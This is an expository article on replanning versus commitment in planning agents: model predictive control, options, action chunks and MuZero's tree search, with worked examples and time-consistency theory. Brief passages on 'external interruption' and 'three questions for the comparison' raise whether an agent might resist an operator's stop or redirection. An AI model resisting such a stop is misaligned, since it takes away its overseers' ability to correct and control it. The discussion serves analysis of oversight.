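# Replanning at every step versus committing to a course of action: model predictive control, MuZero and options

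## Background: plans, policies and commitment over many steps

An agent that plans ahead, such as a refinery's control computer, a game-playing program or a robot, has to settle two separate questions: how far ahead to plan, and how much of the plan to carry out before planning again. Some agents plan many steps, carry out only the first, and then plan again from the state they reach. Others choose a course of action and follow it until it ends.

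A delivery robot in a town with a grid of streets has to reach a customer's door ten blocks away. It plots a ten-step route, one block to a step. It can drive one block, discard the other nine steps and plot a new route, repeating this at each crossing, or it can follow the original route to the end. If the map is right and nothing changes on the way, both methods get the robot to the door in ten blocks, and the only difference is that the first plots ten routes and the second plots one.

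Now suppose a van parks across the sixth block after the robot has set off. A robot that replans at every crossing takes the van into account as soon as it sees it, and drives a couple of extra blocks to get around it. A robot that follows its list of moves without looking drives up to the van, fails to move on step six, carries out the last four steps from the wrong crossing, and stops one block away from the door.

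Constant replanning also has drawbacks. According to *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, replanning after every small motion takes a lot of computation and can make behaviour hesitant, while committing to a long course of action can make the agent slow to react to contact, disturbances or a mistaken belief. The survey treats how often to replan as an open question.

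### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical setting for these problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five ingredients:

- a set of states, which for the robot means the crossing it is at and where the obstacles are;
- a set of actions, here the four directions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action;
- a reward after each action, say −1 for every block driven, so that short routes score best;
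- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent tries to make the expected return as large as possible, where the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for the numbers: with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Control engineers describe the same setup in other words. Their agent is a controller, their environment is a plant, and they minimise costs where reinforcement learning researchers maximise rewards.

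A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state the agent might reach. A plan, in the simplest case, is a list of actions from one starting state. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy from there. With a reward of −1 per block and no discounting, the value of a crossing is minus the expected number of blocks the robot still has to drive.

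The best achievable values satisfy an equation that links each state to its successors:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of E[r + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over what may happen. This has a slightly surprising consequence. An agent that knew these values exactly, and could predict the results of single actions, would never need a long plan. It could look one step ahead in each state, take the action with the highest total, and behave optimally. Long plans are useful because exact values are rarely available for a problem of any size, and computing several steps explicitly makes up for some of what the agent does not know.

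To compute those steps the agent needs a model of the environment, which is anything that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. The robot's street map, a set of chemical equations and a trained neural network can all be models. Murphy notes that planning at the moment of action can be slow, because every step requires a search or an optimisation, but that it produces an action fitted to the current state. A policy learned beforehand has to generalise to that state instead.

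### Horizon, execution length and the part nobody executes

The planning horizon, written H, is the number of future steps a plan covers. The execution length, written m, is the number of actions the agent carries out before it plans or chooses again. Both robots above have H = 10, but the one that plots at every crossing has m = 1 and the other has m = 10. Values in between are also possible. With m = 3, the robot would plot four times on its way to the door.

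The plan tail is the part of the plan that comes after the actions the agent executes before it next replans. With H = 10 and m = 1, the tail is nine steps long. Those nine steps influenced the robot's choice of the first step, but it may never drive them. Receding-horizon replanning is the general term for computing a plan of several steps, executing only its beginning, and then planning again from the new state. The horizon is called receding because the end of the plan moves forward as the agent does, so the agent never reaches it.

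If the customer lives forty blocks away, a ten-step plan stops well short of the door, so the robot needs a way to judge whether the plan ends in a good place. It can use a terminal value, which is an estimate, added at the end of the planning horizon H, of the rewards that come after. The discount factor also limits how far ahead an agent looks, but it does so by setting how much distant rewards matter, while H sets how many steps the agent plans explicitly.

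H and m are easy to confuse because many systems link them, but recent robotics experiments separate them. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It varies H when fine-tuning the model and m only when running it. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) holds H at 15 and varies m from 1 to 15. Both papers call m the "execution horizon".

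A decision point is a moment when the agent compares alternatives and may change course. A planner has a decision point at every step when m = 1 and at every tenth step when m = 10.

### Acting with and without feedback

Open-loop actions, like those of the robot that ran into the van, are fixed in advance, while closed-loop actions depend on what the agent observes along the way.

Murphy uses a textbook example to show how open-loop planning can reduce an agent's reward. An agent makes two moves, each either up or down. If the first move is down, the agent receives 20 whatever it does next. If the first move is up, the agent lands in one of two states with equal probability. In one state, moving up again gives 30 and moving down gives nothing; in the other, the rewards are reversed. An agent that must choose both moves in advance expects 15 from either plan that starts with up, because its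 second move will be wrong half the time, so it goes down and receives 20. An agent that can observe its state after the first move goes up, chooses the right second move, and receives 30 every time.

Murphy adds that replanning at each step can reduce the harm. It does for the van, but it would not help in this example. An agent that evaluates only fixed sequences compares 20 with 15 at the start and goes down, and by the time it replans, it can no longer reach the 30. Execution can therefore be closed-loop even though the agent chooses each action as if it will learn nothing on the way. Planners that branch on possible observations avoid this mistake but require more computation.

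### Options and action chunks

An option is a course of action defined by a set of states where it may begin, a policy to follow, and a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the term and uses opening a door as one example. This option is available only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action is also an option, one that always lasts one step.

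An agent that commits to an option is committing to a policy, so it can still respond to what it observes along the way. If its hand slips off a doorknob, the policy has it reach again. Sutton and colleagues define options as "closed-loop policies" for this reason, and they treat a fixed sequence of actions as a special case. Until the option ends, however, the agent stops comparing it with other things it could be doing.

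Suppose the delivery robot chooses the option "drive to the station". It can steer round a pedestrian, wait at a red light and squeeze past a badly parked van without re-evaluating whether the station is still the right place to go. The commitment acts as a kind of memory, because the robot's next movement depends on the option under way as well as the current state. Sutton and colleagues point out that an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may call for different actions in the same state.

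The modern name for the blind case is an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that a learned policy outputs at once. Robots commonly execute the first part of a chunk open-loop before taking in new observations. Zeng and colleagues report that leading systems run this way for as long as half a second to a second at a time. Chunks and options both last several steps, but an option's policy can respond if a grasp slips partway through, while a robot running a chunk open-loop can't respond until its next observation.

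| What the delivery robot does | When new observations affect its movement | When it compares alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Plots ten steps, drives one (m = 1) | Every block | Every block |
| Plots ten steps, drives three without looking (m = 3) | Every third block | Every third block |
| Drives the whole list without looking (m = 10) | After the tenth step | After the tenth step |
| Follows the option "drive to the station" | Every block | When the option ends |

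Reacting quickly and reconsidering often are different properties, but they are easy to confuse because the two columns match in the first three rows. The columns differ for the option, since an agent following one can react to each new state without reconsidering its choice of option.

### Two senses of interruption

The word "interruption" has a technical meaning in the literature on options that is a long way from its everyday one.

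In option interruption, the agent itself decides whether to end an option early. Sutton and colleagues consider an agent that, at each step of an option, compares the estimated value of continuing to that of stopping and choosing again. If choosing again is worth more, the agent ends the option. The robot on its way to the station might drop that option because a shorter street has just cleared, even though its goal is the same as before.

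External interruption comes from outside the agent, as when an operator presses the stop button or a dispatcher cancels the delivery. The change need not look better by the agent's own estimates, and it may look much worse. A related case is a new goal from outside, which in MDP terms replaces the reward function, so the values the agent computed for the old goal may no longer be useful. An agent's readiness to interrupt its own options is therefore not evidence that it will accept a stop from someone else.

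Some experiments now directly test how policies respond to outside changes. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a robot benchmark, introduces the same change in two matched runs, but in one of them the change comes after the policy has begun the instruction it affects. The runs are identical up to that instruction, so the comparison isolates the effect of timing. Other variants discard the robot's queued actions or return the robot to the start of the instruction. None of these changes is an order to stop, so the benchmark measures speed of response more than any resistance to interruption.

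### Where the two patterns came from

Receding-horizon control became known as model predictive control in oil refineries and chemical plants, which began using it in the 1970s. Shell first applied it in 1973, and Richalet and colleagues presented a separate method in 1976. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, point to earlier versions of the idea in a moving-horizon controller that Propoi described in 1963 and in a 1967 textbook, where Lee and Markus proposed measuring the state, computing a course of control, using only its first portion and then measuring again. The attraction was partly economic, since a plant is often most profitable when it runs at several of its limits at once, and a controller that looks ahead can predict a violation before it happens.

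Qin and Badgwell credit Shell's version to engineers at the company, but Skogestad and Adams (2025), in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, credit Charles Cutler alone and reprint the 1969 thesis proposal in which he set out the main ideas. By Cutler's account, a strike in 1973 kept him inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months. He was the process manager of the catalytic cracking department, so he could write the program and try it without anyone's permission.

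Options came out of reinforcement learning in the 1990s, with earlier roots in symbolic planning. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, traces the idea of reusable "skills" to work by Fikes and Nilsson in 1971 and by Thrun and Schwartz in 1994. Several groups then developed theories of actions that take varying amounts of time. In 1999, Sutton and colleagues drew many of these theories together and made it possible to look inside such an action, which earlier theory had treated as indivisible. They mainly wanted to make learning and planning faster. In one of their examples, an agent plans its way through a building room by room instead of cell by cell.

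The two traditions began with different problems. The refinery engineers had a model they could not fully trust and disturbances they could not prevent, and recalculating often corrected for both. The reinforcement learning researchers had tasks with too many small steps to consider one at a time.

### Three questions for the comparison

The difference between the two patterns matters to anyone who has to predict, supervise or redirect such an agent, because it affects the answers to three questions. The first is whether the effective decision is the ten-step route, the single block the robot is about to drive, or the earlier choice to head for the station. The second is what an observer learns by inspecting the plan, given that the robot may never execute most of it. The third is how soon the robot's behaviour changes when someone stops it or sends it to a different address, and whether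 the way it chooses actions gives it a reason to resist.

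## Model predictive control, and why its plans change

Model predictive control (MPC) is the form of receding-horizon replanning used in engineering, with an execution length of one. It has spread from refineries to walking robots, quadrotors and miniature racing cars. Its plans change when something unexpected happens, as they should. They can also change when everything goes exactly as predicted, which usually does little harm but in some problems ruins the result.

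### The problem and the loop

Let x be the state, u the action and f the model, so that f(x, u) is the state the model predicts next. Each step of the plan has a stage cost ℓ(x, u), which typically charges for distance from a target and for effort. The end of the plan has a final cost Φ(x), which is the terminal value expressed as a cost. The controller looks for the H actions that minimise

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + Φ(x_H)

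with one stage cost for each of the H steps, under these conditions:

- x₀ is the current state, or the best estimate of it;
- each later state follows from the one before it according to the model;
- every state and action stays within its limits, such as a maximum pressure or motor torque;
- in many designs, the last state x_H lies in a terminal set, a region where the designer knows how to carry on safely.

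The control loop then has four steps:

1. Measure or estimate the current state, and update the target and any forecasts, such as where a moving obstacle will be.
2. Solve the optimisation problem from that state.
3. Apply the first action.
4. Wait for the next time step and start again, with a horizon that is still H steps long.

In the graduate lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) writes that the planned actions after the first "remain predictions; they are not commitments to future actions". If the model, costs and limits stay the same, the first action depends only on the current state. The loop therefore amounts to a policy, but the controller computes it only for the states it reaches.

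Control engineers also use the term "control horizon" for the number of actions that the optimiser may choose freely. Any planned actions after that follow a simple rule, such as repeating the last free one, which makes the problem smaller. The control horizon is unrelated to the execution length m, although the term sounds as if it means the same thing.

### Solving the problem by sampling

If the model and limits are linear and the costs are quadratic, standard software can solve the problem quickly and reliably. Robots rarely meet these conditions. For nonlinear models, engineers often use methods that gradually improve an initial guess, but these may settle on a solution that is only the best among nearby ones. If the model is a neural network or a physics simulator, a solver that only runs the model forwards and compares results can be easier to use.

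The cross-entropy method is a common solver of this type. It works with a probability distribution over whole action sequences and gradually narrows it:

1. Give each of the H planned actions a bell curve with a mean and a spread.
2. Draw a few hundred action sequences from these curves.
3. Run each sequence through the model from the current state and add up its cost.
4. Keep the cheapest tenth or so.
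5. Reset the means and spreads to match the sequences that survived.
6. Repeat from step 2 a few times, then apply the first action of the final mean.

A very small control problem is enough to follow the arithmetic. The state is a single number and the action gets added to it, so x′ = x + u. Each step costs x² + u², which penalises both being far from zero and making large corrections. The plan covers two steps, and its final cost is x². Suppose the system starts at x = 10 and the solver draws just six sequences:

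| Actions | States | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| −6, −1 | 10, 4, 3 | 162 |
| −5, −3 | 10, 5, 2 | 163 |
| −7, −2 | 10, 3, 1 | 163 |
| −8, 0 | 10, 2, 2 | 172 |
| −2, −2 | 10, 8, 6 | 208 |
| 0, −5 | 10, 10, 5 | 250 |

If the solver keeps the best three, their average is −6, −2. This sequence costs 160, less than any of the six, and happens to be the exact optimum. (The samples here are chosen to make that come out. A real solver needs more of them and several rounds.)

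Successive planning problems overlap in all but one step, so the old plan is a good starting point for the new one. A warm start drops the action already carried out, moves the others forward one place and adds a guess at the end. In the cross-entropy method, the shifted plan supplies the means of the initial sampling distribution, so the solver needs fewer rounds. Speed matters because the plant keeps moving while the computer works, and a late plan is based on a state the plant has already left.

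Warm starts also give the controller a sort of memory. Suppose the delivery robot can pass a parked van on the left or the right at about the same cost. A solver that starts from the last plan and improves it will tend to keep to the same side, even though the controller is not committed to it. As Lee points out, a controller that runs only a few solver iterations per step depends on its stored plan as well as the current state.

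If two plans have nearly equal costs, two runs of a solver that uses random sampling may return different plans from the same state, so some changes of plan are sampling noise.

### A plan that changes when nothing has happened

Noise plays no part in the small control problem if the controller solves it exactly, and its plan still changes.

The problem is easiest to solve backwards. At the second step, the controller minimises u² + (x + u)² by halving the state, with u = −x/2. The total cost from that point is 1.5x². At the first step, the controller therefore minimises u² + 1.5(x + u)², which gives u = −0.6x. From x = 10, the plan is to apply −6, which takes the state to 4, and then −2, which takes it to 2.

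The controller applies −6 and the state becomes 4, exactly as predicted. It then plans again over two steps. The rule for the first of two steps is u = −0.6x, so it applies −2.4 rather than the −2 it had planned.

The plan changed because its end moved one step later, even though the model was accurate and nothing disturbed the system. In the original plan, the state of 4 had one step left before the final cost. In the new plan it has two, so there is more time to benefit from a smaller state and a larger correction is worthwhile. If the controller had been working towards a fixed deadline, the horizon would have shrunk to one step and the correction would still have been −2. For this reason, Lee treats a shrinking horizon as a different feedback problem from a receding one.

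Suppose someone shoves the system after the first action, so that it is at 7 instead of 4. A controller committed to the old plan applies −2 and ends up at 5. One that replans applies −4.2 and ends up at 2.8. Even with perfect control from then on, the total cost from 7 would be about 93 for the committed controller and 79 for the one that replans. The shove accounts for only −1.8 of the change from −2 to −4.2, because replanning would have changed the action to −2.4 even if the system had stayed at 4.

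The optimisation should include any limits on the action. If the largest possible correction is 5, a controller that plans without the limit and then clips its plan applies −5, then −2, at a cost of 163. One that plans with the limit applies −5, then −2.5, at a cost of 162.5, because its plan accounts for the smaller first correction. The gap is small here, but it can be much larger for a vehicle that needs to start braking early because its brakes are weak.

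### The final cost that stops the revisions

The controller revised its plan because a final cost of x² is too low. It counts the state at the end of the plan but none of the corrections and states that follow. The exact final cost would be the lowest total cost of controlling the system forever from that state onward.

For this problem that figure has the form px², and p has to satisfy a consistency condition: paying for one step and then p times the square of the next state must come to px² again. The best action under a final cost of px² is u = −px/(1 + p), which gives

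p = 1 + p/(1 + p)

The positive solution is p ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio. With 1.618x² as the final cost, the controller at x = 10 plans the actions −6.18 and then −2.36. After the first action the state is 3.82, and the controller replans and again chooses −2.36. If nothing disturbs the system, the controller never revises the plan.

The reason is the principle of optimality, on which the mathematician Richard Bellman built dynamic programming in the 1950s. If a course of action is the best from some state, the rest of it is also the best from each later state it reaches, since any improvement to the rest would improve the whole. With the exact final cost, each two-step plan is the start of the best endless course, and the next plan continues that same course from one state further on. With a final cost of x², the controller solves a slightly different problem each time, and the principle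 does not connect one solution to the next.

A longer horizon also helps, since it pushes the error in the final cost further away:

| Final cost | Horizon H | First action | Second action as planned | Second action after replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | −6.000 | −2.000 | −2.400 |
| x² | 3 | −6.154 | −2.308 | −2.367 |
| x² | 5 | −6.180 | −2.360 | −2.361 |
| 1.618x² | 2 | −6.180 | −2.361 | −2.361 |

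Planning five steps ahead instead of two reduces the revision from 0.4 to about 0.001. Lee notes that for any linear system with quadratic costs and no limits, MPC with the exact final cost reproduces the best long-run controller, whatever its horizon. Most systems are too complicated for anyone to calculate that cost exactly, so some methods, such as MuZero, train a neural network to estimate it.

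Revising the plan does little damage in this example. If the two-step controller with final cost x² runs forever from x = 10, its total cost is 161.9, compared with an optimum of 161.8. Carrying out both actions of each plan before replanning would raise the total to 162.5, so replanning at every step partly makes up for the poor final cost even when there are no surprises.

### What the unexecuted tail is for

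A bad enough final cost can make the controller useless. Consider a system that doubles its state at every step unless the controller intervenes, x′ = 2x + u, and a one-step plan with a cost of x² + u² and no final cost. The action can't change the present state, and the plan assigns no cost to the next one, so the lowest-cost action is always u = 0. Replanning at every step gives the same action each time, and the state keeps doubling. Adding a final cost of sx′² makes the state shrink toward zero, but only if s is greater than 1.

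Limits create a further danger, since a controller can steer into a state from which no plan satisfies them. In one of Lee's examples, a cart is moving towards a wall at 1 metre per second, and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the edge of the safety zone is 0.15 metres away, the cart will cross it whatever the controller does, however often it replans. Yet a plan that covers only the next tenth of a second would still satisfy the limit, because it ends with the cart 5 centimetres short of the edge.

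Engineers want a guarantee that this cannot happen. This guarantee, called recursive feasibility, means that if the controller can find an acceptable plan now, it will be able to find one at every later step. The standard way to ensure both recursive feasibility and stability relies on the part of the plan that the controller never carries out. Lee outlines the argument and refers readers to *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne et al., 2000).

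The designer needs a backup rule for every state in the terminal set. The backup action must respect all the limits and keep the state inside the set. It must also reduce the final cost by at least the stage cost of that step:

Φ(next x) ≤ Φ(x) − ℓ(x, u)

In other words, the final cost must be at least the cost of one more step of the backup rule plus the final cost of the state that step leads to.

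1. The controller finds its best plan, which has total cost V and ends in the terminal set. It applies the first action, and the system moves to the predicted state.
2. Take the old plan, remove the action just applied and add one backup action at the end. The old actions were acceptable before and still are, and the backup action is acceptable by design. So at least one acceptable plan exists at the new state.
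3. The shifted plan no longer has to pay the first stage cost. The extra step at the end adds nothing overall, because the drop in the final cost covers it. So the shifted plan costs no more than V minus the first stage cost.
4. The controller now looks for the best plan from the new state, which can't cost more than the shifted one.

The optimal cost therefore falls at every step by at least the stage cost just incurred. It cannot fall below zero, so the stage costs must shrink towards zero and, under mild technical conditions, the system settles at its target.

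A final cost of 2x² meets the requirement in the small control problem. From x = 10, the best plan is −6.25 and then −2.5, with a total cost of 162.5. The first step accounts for 139.06, leaving 23.44. At the new state of 3.75, the shifted plan, which ends with a backup action that removes two thirds of the state, has a cost of 22.92. The best new plan has a cost of 22.85. The controller never carries out the shifted plan, but because that plan was available, the best new plan's cost had to be below 23.44.

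A final cost of x² doesn't meet the requirement, and the inequality fails. The first plan has a remaining cost of 24 after its first step, but the best new plan from x = 4 has a cost of 25.6. The controller still works, since it shrinks the state by 60% at each step. The conditions are therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary.

Designers often want to avoid a terminal set because it can be hard to compute and rules out some starting states. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) replaces it with an extra finite stretch of plan and gives that stretch's cost an adjustable weight. Increasing the weight enlarges the region of states for which the method can certify stability, even if the main horizon stays the same. In a numerical example, the method obtains such regions with very short horizons. Here too, the guarantee comes from a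 part of the plan well beyond the next action.

All of this assumes the model is right. If a gust of wind moves the system somewhere the plan did not predict, the shifted plan starts from the wrong state and may break a limit. More elaborate versions of MPC leave safety margins for disturbances up to a stated size. If the solver crashes or misses its deadline, the controller can follow the rest of the last plan, provided that someone has checked it is still safe.

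### Time consistency

The move from −2 to −2.4 is a mild case of time inconsistency, a problem economists have studied since the 1950s. An agent is time-consistent if it still prefers its earlier plan when nothing unexpected has happened. Even a time-consistent agent can drop its plan when it is given a new goal, but that raises separate questions about interruption.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) begins with the example that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of such behaviour, reproduces this switch. In one version, a delay of n days divides the value of a reward by 1 + n. At first, the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.44, and the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.23. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth 55 and the $100 is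 worth 100.

A planner with a receding horizon also changes the weight it gives a reward as time passes. It gives full weight to every reward inside its window and none to those outside, so rewards it had ignored begin to count as the window moves forward. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a case in which this change is disastrous.

At each step, an agent can either wait, which gives no reward, or stop, which ends the game. Stopping at step n gives a reward of n/(n + 1). This is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on, always rising but never reaching 1. The agent weighs the rewards of the current step and the next one equally and ignores all later rewards.

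At step 1 the agent can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, planning to stop at step 2. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. The payment at the next step is always larger, so the agent never stops. It earns nothing, even though it predicted the results of its actions perfectly and each plan was the best available by its own criterion. If it had carried out its first two-step plan, it would have earned 2/3.

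In the stopping game, commitment beats replanning even without any saving in computation. The first action of every plan is to wait, and all of the plan's value comes from later actions, so an agent that always replans after the first action never collects any of it. The small control problem avoids this failure because the first action of every plan there is useful. An action of −6 brings the state most of the way to zero, whatever the controller does next.

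### What makes an agent stop

One remedy is to give the agent a fixed lifetime. Suppose it counts every reward up to step 10 and nothing after that. At the start it plans to wait until step 10 and collect 10/11. At step 5 it still plans to do so, because the deadline has not moved, and at step 10 it collects the reward, because later rewards don't count. This is the shrinking horizon again, and its drawback is that somebody has to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

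Discounting by a constant factor γ, known as geometric discounting, also works, and it needs no deadline. With γ = 0.9, the values at the start of the game are:

| Stop at step | Payment | Payment × 0.9ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.525 |

The agent plans to stop at step 3. When it gets there, it compares 0.75 for stopping now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for stopping at the next step, and it stops as planned. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.999, stops at step 31.

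Without discounting or a deadline, a better terminal value would not have fixed the original agent, because stopping later always pays more and so the game has no best plan. The most accurate terminal value would be 1, the limit that the payments approach, and an agent that used it would keep waiting. With γ = 0.9 the problem disappears, and even an agent that looks only two steps ahead stops at step 3.

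Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that knows it will change its mind. Such an agent can treat its later selves as other players in a game and choose its action based on what they will do. With the two-step window, the stopping game has exactly two stable arrangements: the agent is prepared to stop at every odd step, or at every even step. Under the even arrangement, it waits at step 1 and stops at step 2, because it knows that its self at step 3 would refuse to stop and that step 4 is beyond its window. It earns 2/3, the same as if it had committed itself at the start. Under the odd arrangement it earns only 1/2, and the theory doesn't determine which arrangement the later selves will expect. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason to choose a time-consistent way of discounting.

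Their main theorem identifies all of them. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward that arrives at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α such that

d(k, t) = α · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

The weights may all grow or shrink together over time, but their ratios must stay as they were at the start. Constant ratios are enough to prevent reversals, because multiplying every weight by the same number can't change which plan ranks highest. To show that they are also necessary, Lattimore and Hutter imagine a choice between rewards at two different times, with the amounts set so that the agent is indifferent at the start. If the ratio of the two weights later changed, the agent would no longer be indifferent, and a slight adjustment of the amounts would produce a reversal.

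The two-step window fails this test. At step 1, it gives the reward of step 2 a weight of 1 and the reward of step 3 a weight of 0, but at step 2 it gives both a weight of 1. The fixed lifetime passes because its weights never change.

The theorem implies a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent rule among those that weight a reward only by how far away it is. Any agent that applies the same discounting rule every day weights rewards this way. For such an agent, the weight given at time 2 to a reward at time t + 1 equals the weight given at time 1 to a reward at time t. By the theorem, it also equals α times the weight given at time 1 to a reward at time t + 1. So each weight in the original list is the one before it divided by α, which is geometric discounting.

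### Procrastination in a simulation, and how much to worry

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, produced the same behaviour in a working planner. Their agent knew its environment exactly, so model errors could not explain its behaviour. It could choose between action 0, which gave 4 points immediately, and action 1, which gave nothing until the agent had taken it six times in a row, and then gave 1,000. The agent planned ten steps ahead, took one action and planned again.

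Under one setting of hyperbolic discounting, the plan at every step was 0111111000, which meant taking 4 points now and then starting to work towards the 1,000. (The zeros at the end appear only because a second prize lay beyond the ten-step horizon.) The agent took action 0, then made the same plan again, and repeated this for all 200 steps. Anyone who read its plan at any step would have expected it to switch to action 1 at the next. It finished with 792 points, whereas taking action 1 throughout would have earned 33,000. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating".

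The effect appeared at only one of the eleven hyperbolic settings they tried. At the others, the agent kept to its plan throughout, whether that was to take the small reward or to work towards the large one. Geometric discounting never produced the effect, although with γ = 0.5 the agent sometimes switched between the two courses because their values were so close that errors in the sampled search could change its choice.

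Agents with a fixed, sliding horizon are common, and include programs that play board games by searching a set number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that serious time-inconsistency "seems rare" in such programs, and they suggest that few strategic games have rewards like those in the stopping game. They also prove that the sum of the differences between an agent's successive sets of weights limits its loss, so an agent whose weights are nearly time-consistent loses little. A planner that cuts off geometric discounting at a fixed depth therefore loses little if the depth is large enough.

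MPC's stability conditions rule out the failure seen in the stopping game. They require a positive stage cost whenever the system is away from its target, and a final cost at least as large as the cost of continuing. Each step the controller waits therefore adds to the total cost, and the optimal cost must still fall at every step. The risk is greater for a planner that has no cost for waiting, a reward that grows with delay and a horizon that keeps moving forward indefinitely.

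## MuZero: a tree search that yields one action at a time

In ordinary MPC, an engineer supplies the model and the final cost. MuZero, a DeepMind agent, learns both. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* and trained it on three board games and 57 Atari games without giving it a simulator of any of them. MuZero follows the receding-horizon loop of looking ahead, taking one action, and looking ahead again. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes MPC as the subroutine that MuZero uses for acting. However, MuZero's solver is a tree search, which doesn't return a list of actions.

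### Three learned functions

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, searched inside a perfect simulator of the game. MuZero searches inside a neural network with three parts:

- The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last 32 Atari frames, into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers that becomes the root of the search.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
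- The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action (the policy) and an estimate of the return from there (the value).

MuZero's hidden states are trained only to lead to good predictions of reward, policy and value. They don't have to resemble the real board or screen, so anyone who wants to know which position a hidden state represents has to decode it. The search considers only legal moves from the actual position, but it doesn't check legality deeper in the tree and can even continue past the end of the game. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

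The dynamics function is also deterministic. Each action leads to a single predicted state, so the tree branches on actions but not on what the agent might observe. In the earlier two-move example with rewards of 20 and 30, such a tree has only one node after "up" and cannot represent a different second move for each outcome. The value function may reduce this problem, because it is learned from real games in which the agent saw the outcome before it moved again.

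### One simulation

The nodes of the tree are hidden states and its edges are actions. Every edge stores a visit count N, a mean value Q and a prior P, the probability that the prediction function gave to that action. One search consists of many simulations, and each simulation has three phases:

1. Selection: starting at the root, follow the action with the highest score at each node until you reach an action that the search has not tried there before.
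2. Expansion: use the dynamics function to predict the reward and hidden state that this action leads to, and the prediction function to get the new node's value and priors. Add the node to the tree.
3. Backup: combine the rewards along the path with the new node's value, then update Q and N for every edge on the path.

The score in the selection phase, known as PUCT, is

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √n / (1 + N(a))

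where n is the total number of visits to all actions at that node. The first term favours actions that have turned out well so far. The second favours actions that have a high prior but few visits, and it shrinks as the visits to an action accumulate. The factor c is 1.25 + log((n + 19,653)/19,652), which is close to a constant: after 800 visits it has grown only to 1.29. In games where scores have no fixed range, MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far.

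### Five simulations by hand

As an example, a one-player puzzle has two actions at every step, left and right. It gives no reward before the end and there is no discounting, so the value of a state is the estimated chance of solving the puzzle from there. At the root, the network's prior is 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right. An untried action has Q = 0.

Before the first simulation, n is zero, so both actions score zero. If the higher prior breaks ties, the search goes left. Suppose the network gives the new node a value of 0.5. Left now has one visit and a mean value of 0.5.

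In the second simulation, left scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.875, and right scores 1.25 × 0.4 × 1/1 = 0.5. The search goes left again, then left once more at the next node. The network's value for the resulting state is only 0.1, and the backup lowers the mean value of the first left action to 0.3.

That is enough to change the search's direction. In the third simulation, left scores 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 1.414/3 = 0.654, while right, still untried, scores 1.25 × 0.4 × 1.414 = 0.707. The search goes right and finds a state worth 0.8. Two more simulations follow the same rules:

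| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path | Value of new node | Visits (left, right) | Mean value (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.50, none |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.500 | left, left | 0.1 | 2, 0 | 0.30, none |
| 3 | 0.654 | 0.707 | right | 0.8 | 2, 1 | 0.30, 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.733 | 1.233 | right, left | 0.7 | 2, 2 | 0.30, 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 1.083 | right, left, right | 0.9 | 2, 3 | 0.30, 0.80 |

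After the third simulation, left still has more visits than right, even though right has a much higher estimated value. Visit counts lag behind value estimates, and they catch up only because the search keeps choosing the action with the highest score.

### What comes out of the search

The search returns an estimate of the root's value and a probability for each first action, based on its share of the visits at the root. Here that is 40% for left and 60% for right. A temperature T can sharpen the distribution by raising each visit count to the power 1/T before the counts are converted into probabilities. At T = 0.25, right would get 84%. During Atari training, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered T from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, so that the agent explored less as it improved. After training, the agent usually takes the most-visited action (*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, 2026).

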